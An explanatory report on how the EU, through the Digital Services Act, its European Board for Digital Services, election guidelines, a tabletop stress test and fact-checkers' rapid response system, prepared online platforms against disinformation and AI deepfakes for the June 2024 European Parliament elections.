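# How the EU prepared online platforms for the June 2024 European Parliament elections: the European Board for Digital Services, the stress test and the evidence on AI manipulation

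## Who was responsible for what before the vote

Voters in the 27 member states of the European Union elected a new European Parliament between 6 and 9 June 2024. About 360 million people were eligible to vote and roughly half did, according to the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025). Each member state runs its own part of the election, mostly under its own law. However, much of the campaign had moved onto social media and search services that operate across the EU. These services were covered by a new EU law on online intermediaries, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which had applied in full since 17 February 2024, less than four months before the first polling day.

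These were also the first European elections since generative AI tools came into wide public use. Officials worried about AI-generated disinformation, meaning false or misleading text, images, sound or video made or altered with these tools. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person or event.

The platforms had to do most of the work of reducing these risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could punish them if they did not. National regulators had a smaller role, mainly through an advisory body, the European Board for Digital Services, which first met on 19 February.

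### The duty to look for election risks

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has designated as very large. Under Article 34, each company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design of its service or the way people use it. It must do so at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The company must examine its recommender systems (the software that picks what each user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data handling. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example through automated accounts, and differences between regions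 and languages.

Article 35 then requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. It lists eleven kinds of measure, including changes to recommender systems, more resources for moderation and prominent marking of deepfakes. All eleven are optional, so a platform must address election risks adequately but initially decides for itself how to do so. In early 2024 AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, noted in its response to the Commission's consultation on elections that there was still no guidance on how to assess a systemic risk, and that the rules giving researchers access to platform data were late.

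Article 56 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these two articles. The Commission shares enforcement of most of the DSA's other rules for very large platforms with the member state where the company has its main EU establishment. It can demand documents, inspect premises and order interim measures, and it can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By the time of the vote, it had sent several requests for information about election risks and had opened proceedings against Meta and X. A national regulator that suspects a very large platform of neglecting such risks cannot bring its own case, but it can send the Commission a reasoned request to look into the matter.

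### What the Board could and could not do

Every member state had to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator, its lead regulator for the DSA, by 17 February 2024. The Board brings these coordinators together as an independent advisory group, represented by senior officials. Under Articles 61 to 63, each member state has one vote and the Board decides by simple majority. The Commission chairs the Board, convenes its meetings, prepares the agenda and provides administrative support, but has no vote. The Board may issue opinions and recommendations to the coordinators, advise the Commission on its cases against very large platforms, support joint investigations and contribute to guidelines and codes of conduct. It cannot open cases against platforms, give them orders or fine them.

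Julian Jaursch argues in *More than an advisory group* that the official description understates the Board's role. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can require emergency measures from very large platforms only if the Board has recommended it. When a platform that has broken the rules proposes a plan to fix the problem, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion on the plan. Three national coordinators acting together can also have the Board ask their counterpart in another country to investigate a platform there. These legal powers apply to the Commission or national regulators, not directly to platforms. For the June elections, the Board was mostly useful for sharing knowledge between regulators who had come to the DSA from different fields: media in Ireland and Austria, telecoms in Romania, and consumer protection in Latvia.

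The Board was also very new. Kroet (2024) reported in *Digital services oversight board to start meeting*, three days before the Board first met, that election guidelines would be among its first tasks. Jaursch thought the Board existed only in rudimentary form after that meeting, since some countries had yet to designate a coordinator. It met four times before the vote, and the coordinators discussed election integrity at the fourth meeting, on 28 May (European Commission, *Fourth Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services*).

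Some member states still had no Digital Services Coordinator by the time of the vote. On 24 April, the same day that it ran a simulation exercise with the platforms, the Commission opened infringement procedures against six states. It announced that Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not designated a coordinator, while Cyprus, Czechia and Portugal had designated one without giving it the necessary powers. Kroet (2024) reported in *Poland and Slovakia fail to appoint online platform regulators* that those two countries had yet to make an appointment in early July. On 25 July, six more states received letters, bringing the total to twelve of the 27, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Coordinators*: Belgium, Spain, Croatia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Belgium, which had held the presidency of the Council of the EU during the campaign, still had no coordinator.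 The Commission eventually took five states to the EU's Court of Justice, according to a news digest, ICT Business' *April Tesla Sales Dive Across Europe*.

The gaps left some countries without a fully empowered regulator to take users' complaints or act as the platforms' national point of contact. They did not weaken the Commission's own power over election risks, and Article 62 allows the Board to work with members missing. AlgorithmWatch was fairly relaxed about the gaps and expected the coordinators to be useful as conveners even without full legal designation.

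At its first meeting the Board set up an ad hoc working group on elections. The group was to gather what coordinators and other national authorities knew about electoral matters within the DSA's scope, and to learn about country-specific problems. Its clearest contribution was to the Board's post-election report. The Board discussed the group's draft on 12 July, according to the European Commission's *Sixth Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2024), and published the report on 29 July. The group's role in the election guidelines is less clear. The Commission finalised them in cooperation with the coordinators through Board meetings, and the Board had met only twice when the Commission approved the text.

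The group then became a standing group on information integrity, according to the European Commission's *Il-Bord Ewropew għas-Servizzi Diġitali jippubblika rapport* (2024), the Maltese version of the notice on the report. It is now Working Group 4 of eight. The European Commission explains that it covers elections, foreign interference and disinformation, that any coordinator may join and that a Commission official chairs it. Its members later wrote a handbook for their colleagues, the European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), which the Board has since updated.

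### The election guidelines, step by step

Article 35 allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation. It consulted on the election guidelines from 8 February to 7 March 2024 and received 77 replies. It approved the content on 26 March (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms*, 2024) and published the official version a month later (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms*, 2024). The guidelines recommend that measures be working one to six months before an electoral period and continue for at least a month after the election. The Commission approved the text ten weeks before polling, so a platform that waited for it could not have had measures working six months before the electoral period.

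The Commission recommends that platforms set up a dedicated, clearly identifiable team for each election, in proportion to the risk, with staff who speak the local language and know the country. The team should cover content moderation, fact-checking, cybersecurity, foreign interference and fundamental rights.

Voters should then be able to find official information on how and where to vote. A platform can show it in banners, pop-ups or search panels, or link to the electoral authority's website.

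The Commission asks platforms to give users real choices over what recommender systems show them, and to use clear and transparent methods to make disinformation less prominent. This covers, for example, deceptive content that fact-checkers have found false and posts from accounts that have repeatedly spread disinformation. The Commission also wants outside experts to test the systems for weaknesses.

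Political advertisements should carry a clear label in real time, and the label should stay on when users share them. Users should also be able to see who paid, how much, and the main criteria the advertiser used to target them. Platforms should keep a searchable public archive of these advertisements. A platform that bans political advertising altogether needs a verification system to make the ban effective. Influencers should have a tool for declaring that a post contains political advertising.

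For the campaign itself, the Commission recommends an incident response procedure that involves senior leadership and assigns roles within the company. The company should test the procedure beforehand, including through red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and document its decisions so that it can review them later. It might also staff offices around the world so that someone is on duty in every time zone.

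After the vote, each platform should review how well its measures worked. The review should give the average and spread of response times, both for breaches of the platform's rules and for content flagged by users or outside groups, and the reach of the content the platform acted on. The Commission wants a public version and can require platforms to submit the full version confidentially. This is probably the document's most useful recommendation for judging such preparations, because a list of measures doesn't show whether any of them were taken in time.

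### The measures on generative AI

Some of the AI recommendations concern platforms whose own tools can produce AI content, such as a search engine with a built-in chatbot. These companies should make the output detectable through watermarks (signals embedded in the content), metadata, cryptographic proof of origin or other techniques, especially when it concerns candidates, politicians or parties. Before releasing a tool, they should run and document election-focused red-teaming exercises with staff and outside experts, then release it in stages. Afterwards, they should keep measuring how accurately it answers questions about the election. The tool should draw on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, quote them correctly, warn users that it can be wrong and block prompts that break the platform's election rules.

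AlgorithmWatch had asked that chatbots answer questions about elections only with a ranked list of links, as a traditional search engine does, but the Commission did not go that far. The group also objected to blanket instructions such as "should use watermarking", arguing that good practice depends on context and changes quickly. The final text partly addresses this objection by offering watermarks as one technique among several and limiting the AI measures to what is technically feasible.

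Where AI content can spread on a platform, whoever made it, the Commission recommends the following:

- The platform labels deepfakes clearly, tests beforehand whether the labels work, and makes sure they survive when users share the content.
- Users and advertisers get simple tools for labelling their own AI content, and the advertising policy obliges advertisers to use them.
- The platform's rules significantly reduce the reach of AI content that spreads falsehoods about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities, and its recommender system limits the amplification of deceptive AI content in general.
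- Moderation systems look for watermarks, metadata and other marks of origin.
- The platform shares information about deceptive AI content with fact-checkers, to reduce the risk that it takes off elsewhere.

Before a platform bans any kind of deceptive but legal AI content, it should assess the effect on free expression, including parody and satire. The detection measure is limited because a platform can read a watermark only if the maker of the AI tool has added one, and the EU's legal duty to add one did not yet apply in June 2024.

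### The force of guidance that does not bind

The Commission can fine a platform for failing to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures under Article 35, but not for ignoring the guidelines. The guidelines still carry more weight than their name suggests, because they set out what the Commission, the only enforcer of that article, regards as best practice. A platform that departs from them should therefore be ready to show that its own measures deal with the risk. How much more weight they carry is uncertain, since the Commission notes that the right measures depend on the service and that its reading of Article 35 may change with experience. It also offers platforms voluntary reviews of their election measures, but these are not a full assessment of compliance and do not stop it from opening a case later. A platform that followed every recommendation would therefore have a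 good defence, but could still be found in breach.

### The Code and EDMO

The guidelines rely on two arrangements that predate the Board. One is the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary promises by platforms, fact-checkers and others. *Disinformation code needs formal place under DSA, regulators say* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the 2022 version had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, from which each platform chose its own. Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok took part, and the Code's Rapid Response System let fact-checkers and civil society groups alert them to urgent threats. The Code has since become a formal code of conduct under the DSA.

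The other is the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded but independent network of fact-checkers, researchers and media literacy specialists. Its 14 regional hubs cover every member state. For the elections, it set up a task force that issued daily and weekly briefs on circulating disinformation.

### From February to July 2024

The dates of the Board's meetings come from the European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services*.

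| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 February | The Commission opens its consultation on the election guidelines |
| 17 February | The DSA applies in full; deadline for appointing coordinators |
| 19 February | The Board meets for the first time and sets up its working group on elections |
| 26 March | The Commission approves the guidelines |
| 8 April | The EDMO task force starts its briefs |
| 24 April | The Commission runs the stress test and sends letters to six member states without a fully empowered coordinator |
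| 26 April | The guidelines appear in the Official Journal |
| 28 May | The Board holds its last meeting before the vote |
| 6–9 June | European Parliament elections |
| 20 June | The Board creates eight permanent working groups |
| 12 July | The Board discusses the draft post-election report |
| 25 July | The Commission sends letters to six more member states |
| 29 July | The Board publishes the report |

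### Rules that came too late for the vote

In the guidelines, the Commission asked platforms to act early on two other laws. One was the EU regulation on political advertising. The Commission later confirmed that only the regulation's definitions and one substantive rule applied in June 2024. Under that rule, providers of advertising services could not restrict their services for a European political party or a political group in the Parliament solely because of where it was established. The rest of the regulation, including its labelling and transparency duties, has applied since 10 October 2025. Some duties already applied in June 2024 under the DSA, which required very large platforms to keep a public archive of advertisements.

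The other law was the AI Act, which legislators were still adopting when the Commission wrote the guidelines. In June 2024, platforms that labelled deepfakes did so under the DSA's general duty to reduce risk, or because they had promised to. Binding rules on labels took effect on 2 August 2026. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they cover companies that make AI systems as well as those that use them. Chatbots must now make clear to users that they are AI, and AI-generated images and text need a label (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Made by AI?*, 2026). The duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video by technical means followed on 2 December 2026 (iMagazine, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami*, 2026). Platforms' detection systems depend on these marks.

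## How the Commission tested and pressed the platforms

Before the vote, the Commission used measures ranging from voluntary meetings with the platforms, which began in 2023, to formal cases that could end in fines. By the end of April 2024 it had opened such cases against X and Meta.

### Readiness dialogues and roundtables

Since September 2023, the European Commission has held what it calls readiness dialogues on elections with platforms, public authorities and other interested groups. It drew on these dialogues when it wrote the election guidelines.

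A roundtable is a similar meeting about one country's election, usually hosted by that country's Digital Services Coordinator. The platforms explain what they have done or plan to do, while electoral authorities, researchers and civil society groups explain the national context and raise their concerns. In its toolkit, the European Board for Digital Services suggests that coordinators also use their contacts with platforms to discuss gaps in particular measures, including how well those measures work in the local language.

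The DSA does not require platforms to attend these meetings or to act on what they hear there. The meetings can still matter legally, because a company will probably find it hard to call an election risk unforeseeable after an electoral authority has described it to them.

### The information requests on generative AI

On 14 March 2024, the Commission sent formal requests for information about generative AI to eight services: Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they were dealing with the viral spread of deepfakes, automated manipulation that could mislead voters, and AI tools that generate false information. The answers about elections were due by 5 April.

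Such a request requires a company to answer truthfully, but not to change its service. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can demand the information by a formal decision, and then penalise further delay. It threatened Microsoft with such penalties in May, giving the company until the 27th to supply missing information about Bing's AI features.

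By October 2024 the Commission had sent very large platforms and search engines more than fifty requests on subjects including election risks and disinformation. The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) describes such requests as "sometimes resulting in direct corrective action" but gives no example. The Commission can also use the replies as evidence. According to EUbusiness, the material behind its case against Meta included information on generative AI.

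### The stress test of 24 April

The Commission ran the stress test six weeks before polling began. Platforms, Digital Services Coordinators and civil society groups took part. Kroet reported in *Meta, TikTok, X invited to stress-test DSA election guidelines* that attendance was voluntary and that the Commission had invited every very large platform and search engine. The invitation therefore went to Amazon and Booking.com as well as the social networks.

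The organisers invented the scenarios but based them on past attempts to manipulate elections. The European Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms' election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists six kinds, as examples rather than a complete set:

- deepfakes and other uses of AI to distort sound or images
- coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of deceptive accounts pose as independent users
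- attempts to silence people, including through online harassment and threats
- deliberate falsehoods about the electoral process
- online incitement to violence based on manipulated information
- cyber activity in support of information manipulation.

A recent example of the last kind came in April, when hackers broke into the website of the Czech News Agency and published a false report of a Ukrainian plot to assassinate Slovakia's president-elect, Peter Pellegrini.

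Participants tested the measures, procedures and structures that platforms had set up for the election, and looked for places where these fell short of the election guidelines. They also worked out how each group could use the guidelines and the law behind them, and looked for gaps in their cooperation with one another.

The European Commission later described the event as a table-top exercise. In such an exercise, participants talk through how they would respond to an invented incident as it unfolds, without releasing a deepfake on a live service. This can show whether a company has a plan and whether a regulator knows whom to call, but not whether the company's software would catch a deepfake in Bulgarian or how quickly a moderator would act on it at night.

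The Commission also described the purpose differently before and after the event. Beforehand, a spokesperson told Kroet that it was meant to help participants get to know one another's roles and to encourage "a collaborative mindset". Afterwards, the Commission said that it had aimed to test the platforms' readiness. A discussion around a table is a good way for participants to learn one another's roles, but testing readiness requires some measure of what counts as ready, and the Commission did not announce one.

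All six listed kinds of scenario involve people abusing a platform, not risks from the platform's own design, such as a recommender system that gives one candidate far more reach than the others. Quaritsch, in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, found that civil society groups and researchers had reported very unequal reach in the 2024 and 2025 national elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. She thinks platforms have given too little weight to this risk, and to political advertising and undisclosed payments to influencers. The April test may have covered some of these, since the published list was incomplete, but organisers of later tests should make sure to include them.

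### What outsiders cannot judge

The Commission's announcement did not include the scenarios, the names of the companies that attended, or any scores. It also did not describe the gaps that participants found or any fixes that followed. The Board's post-election report of July 2024 summarises the stress test along with the other preparations under the DSA. In its October memo, the Commission listed the exercise among the tools that had "ensured that online platforms contribute to the solutions", but cited no result from the exercise to support this.

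A reader of the announcement therefore can't tell whether X took part, whether any company handled the deepfake scenario badly, or whether anyone fixed a weakness in the 43 days left before polling. The last omission is the most serious for judging the exercise, because finding weaknesses is useful only if someone then fixes them.

### The German test and the toolkit

Germany held a similar test on 31 January 2025, about three weeks before its federal election. The German authorities had asked for it, according to Kroet's *Online platforms participate in stress test ahead of German election*. The Federal Network Agency, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, led the exercise in cooperation with the Commission. It was the first such test for a national election under the DSA, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany* (2025). Table.Media's *DSA* (2025) describes it as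 a tabletop exercise.

This time the European Commission published the names of the companies that took part. Its *German Digital Services Coordinator tests platforms' readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists Google, for YouTube, along with Microsoft, LinkedIn, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X. National authorities and civil society organisations also attended. The same participants had met a week earlier for a roundtable on current trends and the platforms' measures. This order seems sensible, since companies can present their policies at the first meeting and use the second to work through the scenarios.

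However, the published results were hardly more informative than in 2024. Klaus Müller, the agency's president, said after the test that the agency was "well prepared" to respond to online interference. His statement covered the regulator's own readiness but not how the platforms had performed. Quaritsch notes that election observers later reported missing election labels on relevant profiles, Facebook political advertisements that contained disinformation and hate speech, and suspected algorithmic bias on X. These reports do not show that the test failed, because outsiders don't know whether it covered these problems.

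Besides holding meetings, the German coordinator supported access to data and set up channels for responding to incidents, according to Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group.

In February 2025, two days before the German vote, the Board turned this practice into written advice in its toolkit. The toolkit suggests a tabletop exercise shortly before an election if the coordinator thinks the participants would benefit. The exercise can last from two hours to a whole day and can be part of a roundtable. The scenario should draw on past incidents or expected threats and be specific enough to expose problems in the joint response. For snap elections, the Board gives priority to establishing contacts, incident protocols and escalation channels and to handling complaints, and does not include simulations among the most crucial activities.

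All of this is optional. The Board restricts its specific examples, case studies and methodologies to internal use, so a civil society group that wanted to organise its own test would find only an outline in the public version.

A second edition was available by late September 2026. In the accompanying notice, the European Board for Digital Services reports that coordinators regularly used the first edition to organise roundtables, gather information on platforms' election measures and cooperate with the companies. Roundtables appear to have become routine, but the Board does not list stress tests among the uses or say how many coordinators followed the German example and ran one before the other national elections of 2025 and 2026.

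### Choices in designing a test

Voluntary attendance suits an exercise meant to build working relationships. Companies are more likely to send people who know the systems, and to let them speak freely, if they have chosen to come. But the least cooperative company, whose readiness is probably the most in doubt, can stay away. Quaritsch sees this as a general limit of the DSA's collaborative approach and gives the example of X, which kept refusing researchers' requests for election data after losing in court and being fined.

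The host also affects how freely companies speak. The Commission enforces the election duties, and *DSA priorities* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that information casting doubt on a platform's measures can lead to further requests or formal proceedings. The Commission opened its case against Meta six days after the stress test. There is no sign that the test contributed, but a company's lawyers would notice the timing. A national coordinator is a less threatening host because it cannot enforce these duties, though in Germany the Commission also attended.

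The guidelines already recommend that each company test its own incident procedure and document its decisions. The Commission could keep the joint exercise voluntary but use a formal request to require every platform, including any that declined the invitation, to hand over the records of those tests.

A tabletop exercise is cheap, can involve dozens of organisations and cannot harm voters. A live test would yield much better evidence about detection and response times. But planting false election content on a real service could mislead the voters the test is meant to protect, and news that regulators had done so would fuel conspiracy theories. Organisers could instead send a harmless message, agreed in advance, through the real emergency channels at an unannounced hour, and record how long it takes for someone with authority who speaks the right language to answer.

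There are good arguments for confidentiality, since companies will admit weaknesses more readily in private and a published list of unrepaired gaps would help attackers. It is also consistent with the Commission's usual practice. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission applies a general presumption of nondisclosure to the evidence it collects in DSA investigations.

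But one of the Commission's stated reasons for its election work was to reassure citizens, and secret results cannot reassure them. The Commission could publish who attended first, since the German test showed that this is not very sensitive. After the vote, it could publish the types of gap found and whether the companies closed them, because the information is then less useful to an attacker.

The hardest choice is whether to judge platforms against pass marks or through discussion. The guidelines contain no benchmarks for success, and *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024), by Sally Broughton Micova and Daniel Schnurr, tries to supply some. The report draws on focus groups and interviews with 27 people, including election monitors and regulators. It was produced for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation whose members include regulators and companies. Google,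 Microsoft, Booking, Tencent and the French and British regulators were among those that supported the project or gave input.

*Wie der Schutz von Wahlen geprüft werden kann* (Henning, 2024) describes a proposal that starts from what a healthy election needs. Citizens need accurate information about the process, such as where to vote and how officials count the ballots, and enough information and open debate to choose between candidates. From benchmarks in these two areas, the proposal derives 13 negative effects that platforms should help to prevent. It also suggests data for measuring them, including the rates of fact-checked information and the most influential sources of inauthentic activity.

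Broughton Micova and Schnurr intend their benchmarks for a coordinated review after the election, led by the Board and the EU's network of national election authorities. They advise against using them to decide whether a company has complied with the DSA. They want to know whether a measure reduces harm, and fear that a compliance exercise would reward companies for merely meeting formal requirements. One coordinator they interviewed worried about platforms "engaging with meaningless reporting". Services also differ so much that a single standard would be unfair to some and too easy for others.

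Broughton Micova told Henning that it was still unclear where the permitted use of AI tools in campaigning ends and manipulation begins. In India, for example, deepfakes of politicians had been used to campaign in several languages. No one can fairly assess a platform's response to such a video until someone has decided what the right response is.

Some parts of a test do have right answers, though, such as whether a company can reach a responsible manager on a Sunday and whether it corrects a false polling date in every relevant language. Organisers could set pass marks for these and keep discussion for the disputed cases. They would then also have a short list of failures to check again before the vote.

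### The cases against X and Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. The part most relevant to elections concerns information manipulation and whether Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, is effective against it.

The case against Meta followed on 30 April 2024. The Commission suspected that the company was failing to deal with deceptive advertisements, disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It also questioned Meta's policy of demoting political content in the recommender systems of Instagram and Facebook. According to Hausfeld, a third ground was that outsiders lacked an effective tool for monitoring election debate on Meta's services in real time.

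Opening a case does not oblige a company to change its service or prejudge the outcome. The company must cooperate with the investigation and comply with the DSA in the meantime. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission may accept, as IT-Online reported in its coverage of a case against X. Meta responded before the vote. In late May it added public live displays for each of the 27 member states to CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that many researchers used. Meta was already winding the tool down and shut it in August.

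In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its deceptive blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The last two matter indirectly for elections, since outsiders need both to study a campaign. The investigation into information manipulation on X was still open, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission did not publish the decision containing its reasoning until May 2026, as MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports, months after a committee of the US House of Representatives had released it.

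In January 2026 the Commission then extended its investigation to how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, and opened a separate one into Grok, the AI chatbot built into X (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July it accepted X's proposed remedies for the breaches behind the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision that imposed the fine. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, reported in September that the US Justice Department had applied to support X, and that the Commission was ready to defend the fine in court. None of these steps settled the question of information manipulation.

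Meta has received preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that it can answer before any final decision. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations* (European Commission, October 2025) covered researchers' access to data and users' ability to challenge moderation decisions. Euronews (2025) reported at the time that the investigation also covered deceptive advertising and political content, and that the rest of the proceedings were continuing.

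The European Commission announced a further finding on 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It concerns scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated imitations of public figures to promote false investments. The Commission believes Meta failed to learn from experience, although the risk had stayed largely the same through its first four annual risk assessments. This is also a warning against relying on self-assessment for elections. But the Commission announced no finding on disinformation campaigns or the demotion of political content, more than two and a half years after it opened the case.

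Quaritsch wrote in early 2026 that the Commission had not yet published a decision on elections and civic discourse against any platform. She argues that the first such decision could set an official benchmark for adequate election measures, which neither the DSA nor the guidelines provide.

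## How urgent cases were spotted and handled during the campaign

Formal cases against platforms take years, so they can't stop a false story that appears days before a vote. During the 2024 campaign, responding to such stories was mainly the job of fact-checkers and civil society groups. They looked for false stories, published corrections and, in a few cases, alerted the platforms directly through the Rapid Response System.

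### Watching 27 campaigns at once

EDMO set up its election task force in January 2023, almost a year and a half before the vote. Each regional hub had a representative on it. The task force drew on the hubs and more than 50 fact-checking organisations for local detail, according to EDMO's *Final Report Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections*.

From 8 April to 11 June, it sent a bulletin every weekday morning with three or four short items. Its more than 800 subscribers included staff of EU institutions and national governments. Typical items covered an Italian claim that low turnout would trigger a referendum on leaving the EU, and a German claim that voting in the European elections was a crime. A weekly publication compared stories across countries and covered 22 false narratives in nine issues.

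The weekly issues also carried 27 early warnings, which predicted how coming events would be used to spread false stories. For example, when the US Senate approved a new package of military aid for Ukraine, EDMO correctly predicted more false claims that EU countries were joining the fighting. It also published warnings within hours of the shooting of Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, on 15 May. EDMO considers many of the warnings successful but does not say how many came true. Some were probably easy to make, since the same false stories return year after year.

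Stories about the EU rose from 5% of fact-checks by EDMO's network in January to 15% in May, the highest share since EDMO began counting a year earlier. The share depends on what fact-checkers chose to write about, so part of the rise may reflect their own interest in the election.

At a conference in Brussels in May, fact-checkers told EDMO that they particularly feared AI-generated audio in the last days or hours before the vote, because it is hard to verify quickly. EDMO therefore recruited volunteer AI experts for 3 to 10 June and worked with the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on forms for sending them cases and receiving their answers. The experts came from several countries and professions, so a fact-checker could cite a consensus instead of one or two people from the same country, whom angry partisans might discredit or harass. No case required the experts' help, although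 the European Commission's October memo gives the impression that they were used, describing the task force as "assisted by a pool of AI experts".

Governments had a separate way to share information. On 24 April, the day of the stress test, the Belgian presidency activated the Council's crisis response arrangements over foreign interference in the elections. It chose the information-sharing mode, one step below full activation. Member states and EU institutions then exchanged information, but nobody gained new powers over platforms. The Commission contributed to three joint situation reports, and Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that organised criminals and violent extremists might be involved in election disinformation.

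### How the Rapid Response System works

The signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation had promised a rapid response system for elections and crises, and they first ran one for the June 2024 vote. An EDMO representative co-chaired the working group that negotiated the system. Its current rules are on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections* page and closely match the shorter description the signatories published in 2024.

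Only EDMO and signatories that are not platforms may flag a case. The Commission provides logistical support, but neither it nor any other authority can flag cases. This is probably wise, since a government that reported posts through a privileged channel during a campaign would soon be accused of censorship. Authorities can still contact the companies in other ways. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta connected 23 national election authorities to a dedicated reporting channel and 13 Digital Services Coordinators to its channels for governments. A candidate, or a fact-checking group that has not signed the Code, must use the platform's ordinary reporting tools or persuade a signatory to take up the case.

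A flag can concern a post, an account or a wider trend. The case should be urgent, and the organisation that flags it must believe it threatens the integrity of the election. EDMO describes the system as a tool for a limited number of exceptionally severe cases, but nobody checks whether a case is severe enough before it reaches the platform. In practice, the flaggers interpreted the test broadly. Science Feedback's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for the first half of 2024 lists fake accounts of politicians, advertisements attacking French politicians that were run from accounts based in Africa, misleading claims about Covid-19, and defamation.

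The flagger should first report the case through the platform's ordinary tools, then send a notification through the system. The platform reviews the case against its own policies, decides whether and how to act, and discusses the case with the flagger. The published rules set no deadline for any of these steps.

A flag therefore does not require the platform to remove a post or take any other action. If a false post breaks none of the platform's rules, the platform can leave it alone without breaking its promise. National courts and authorities can order platforms to act against illegal content under a separate procedure, set out in Article 9 of the DSA.

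The system now opens automatically four weeks before voting day and closes a week after the election. This short window makes it better suited to handling a deepfake released late in the campaign than a network of accounts that has spent a year building an audience.

### The record: 18 notifications

Fact-checkers and civil society groups sent 18 notifications before the vote: seven to Meta, six to YouTube and five to TikTok. The platforms answered all of them, nine orally, five in writing and four both ways. EDMO reports these outcomes:

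| Outcome | Notifications |
|---|---|
| Full or partial removal of content, or a ban on accounts | 12 |
| Label giving context | 2 |
| Label together with other measures | 1 |
| No action, because the platform found no breach of its rules | 3 |

By this count the platforms acted on 15 of the 18. The Commission's memo cites the same EDMO report but says that 12 "were actioned", probably counting only the removals. However, the memo's previous paragraph includes fact-checking labels as a way of actioning content, so 15 is the better figure by the memo's own usage.

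Neither number shows how much of the flagged material platforms removed, because one notification can cover many items and the 12 include partial removals. For example, Democracy Reporting International's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report describes the system's first notification, which the group sent about TikTok accounts that promoted politicians or parties without making clear who ran them. The group sent four notifications between May and July, the later ones after the European vote, covering 116 accounts in 15 member states. By September TikTok had removed 53 of the accounts.

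X had left the Code in 2023 and was not part of the system. EDMO sent X four notifications through a separate channel. According to EDMO's own assessment of the system, two led to partial removals or bans, and X did not address the other two.

In that assessment, EDMO concludes that the system generally performed well, but adds that no major incident occurred in the last days before the vote, so it is unclear how the system would handle one. EDMO is also concerned about the number of removals and prefers labels except in very exceptional situations, because an unexplained removal can feed conspiracy theories and let people who spread falsehoods pose as martyrs for free speech.

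EDMO did not report in either of its two accounts how long the platforms took to respond. This is the most important missing figure for a system meant to be rapid, because answering every notification is a good result if the answers came within hours, but not if they took a week.

### What happened to ordinary false posts

Most false posts never go through such a channel. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, looked at 1,321 posts that European fact-checkers had debunked between 1 February and 6 June, and checked by hand what each platform had visibly done about them. The posts came from 26 countries. In the summary of Maldita.es' *Platform Response to Disinformation during the EU Election 2024* (2024), 45% had drawn no visible action, though the detailed table in the same study gives 43%. The differences between platforms were much larger than that discrepancy:

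| Platform | Visible action | No visible action | Most common response, as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 89% | 11% | Label linking to a fact-check (77%) |
| Instagram | 71% | 29% | Label linking to a fact-check (56%) |
| TikTok | 40% | 60% | Removal (32%) |
| X | 29% | 71% | Community Note (14%) |
| YouTube | 24% | 76% | Information panel or a note on the source (10% each) |

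Even YouTube's low figure overstates its response. Its panels gave general information about climate change, and its source notes told viewers that a video came from a public broadcaster, but neither explained what was false. Of the 20 most viewed posts that drew no visible action, 18 were on X, each with more than 1.5 million views. Platforms took no visible action on 56% of false claims about the integrity of the election, the subject closest to the Rapid Response System's purpose.

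Maldita.es could not see whether a platform had quietly reduced a post's reach, so some posts in the "no action" column may have been shown to fewer people. It may also have overstated how many posts platforms removed, because it counted posts as removed even if users had deleted them. The posts were not a random sample. They came from Elections24Check, a database to which more than 40 fact-checking organisations contributed (Mündges 2024, *What We Learned Running the Biggest Election-Related Fact-Checking Database in Europe*). The Google News Initiative supported the project, which makes it harder to attribute the poor result for Google's own YouTube to hostility towards the company.

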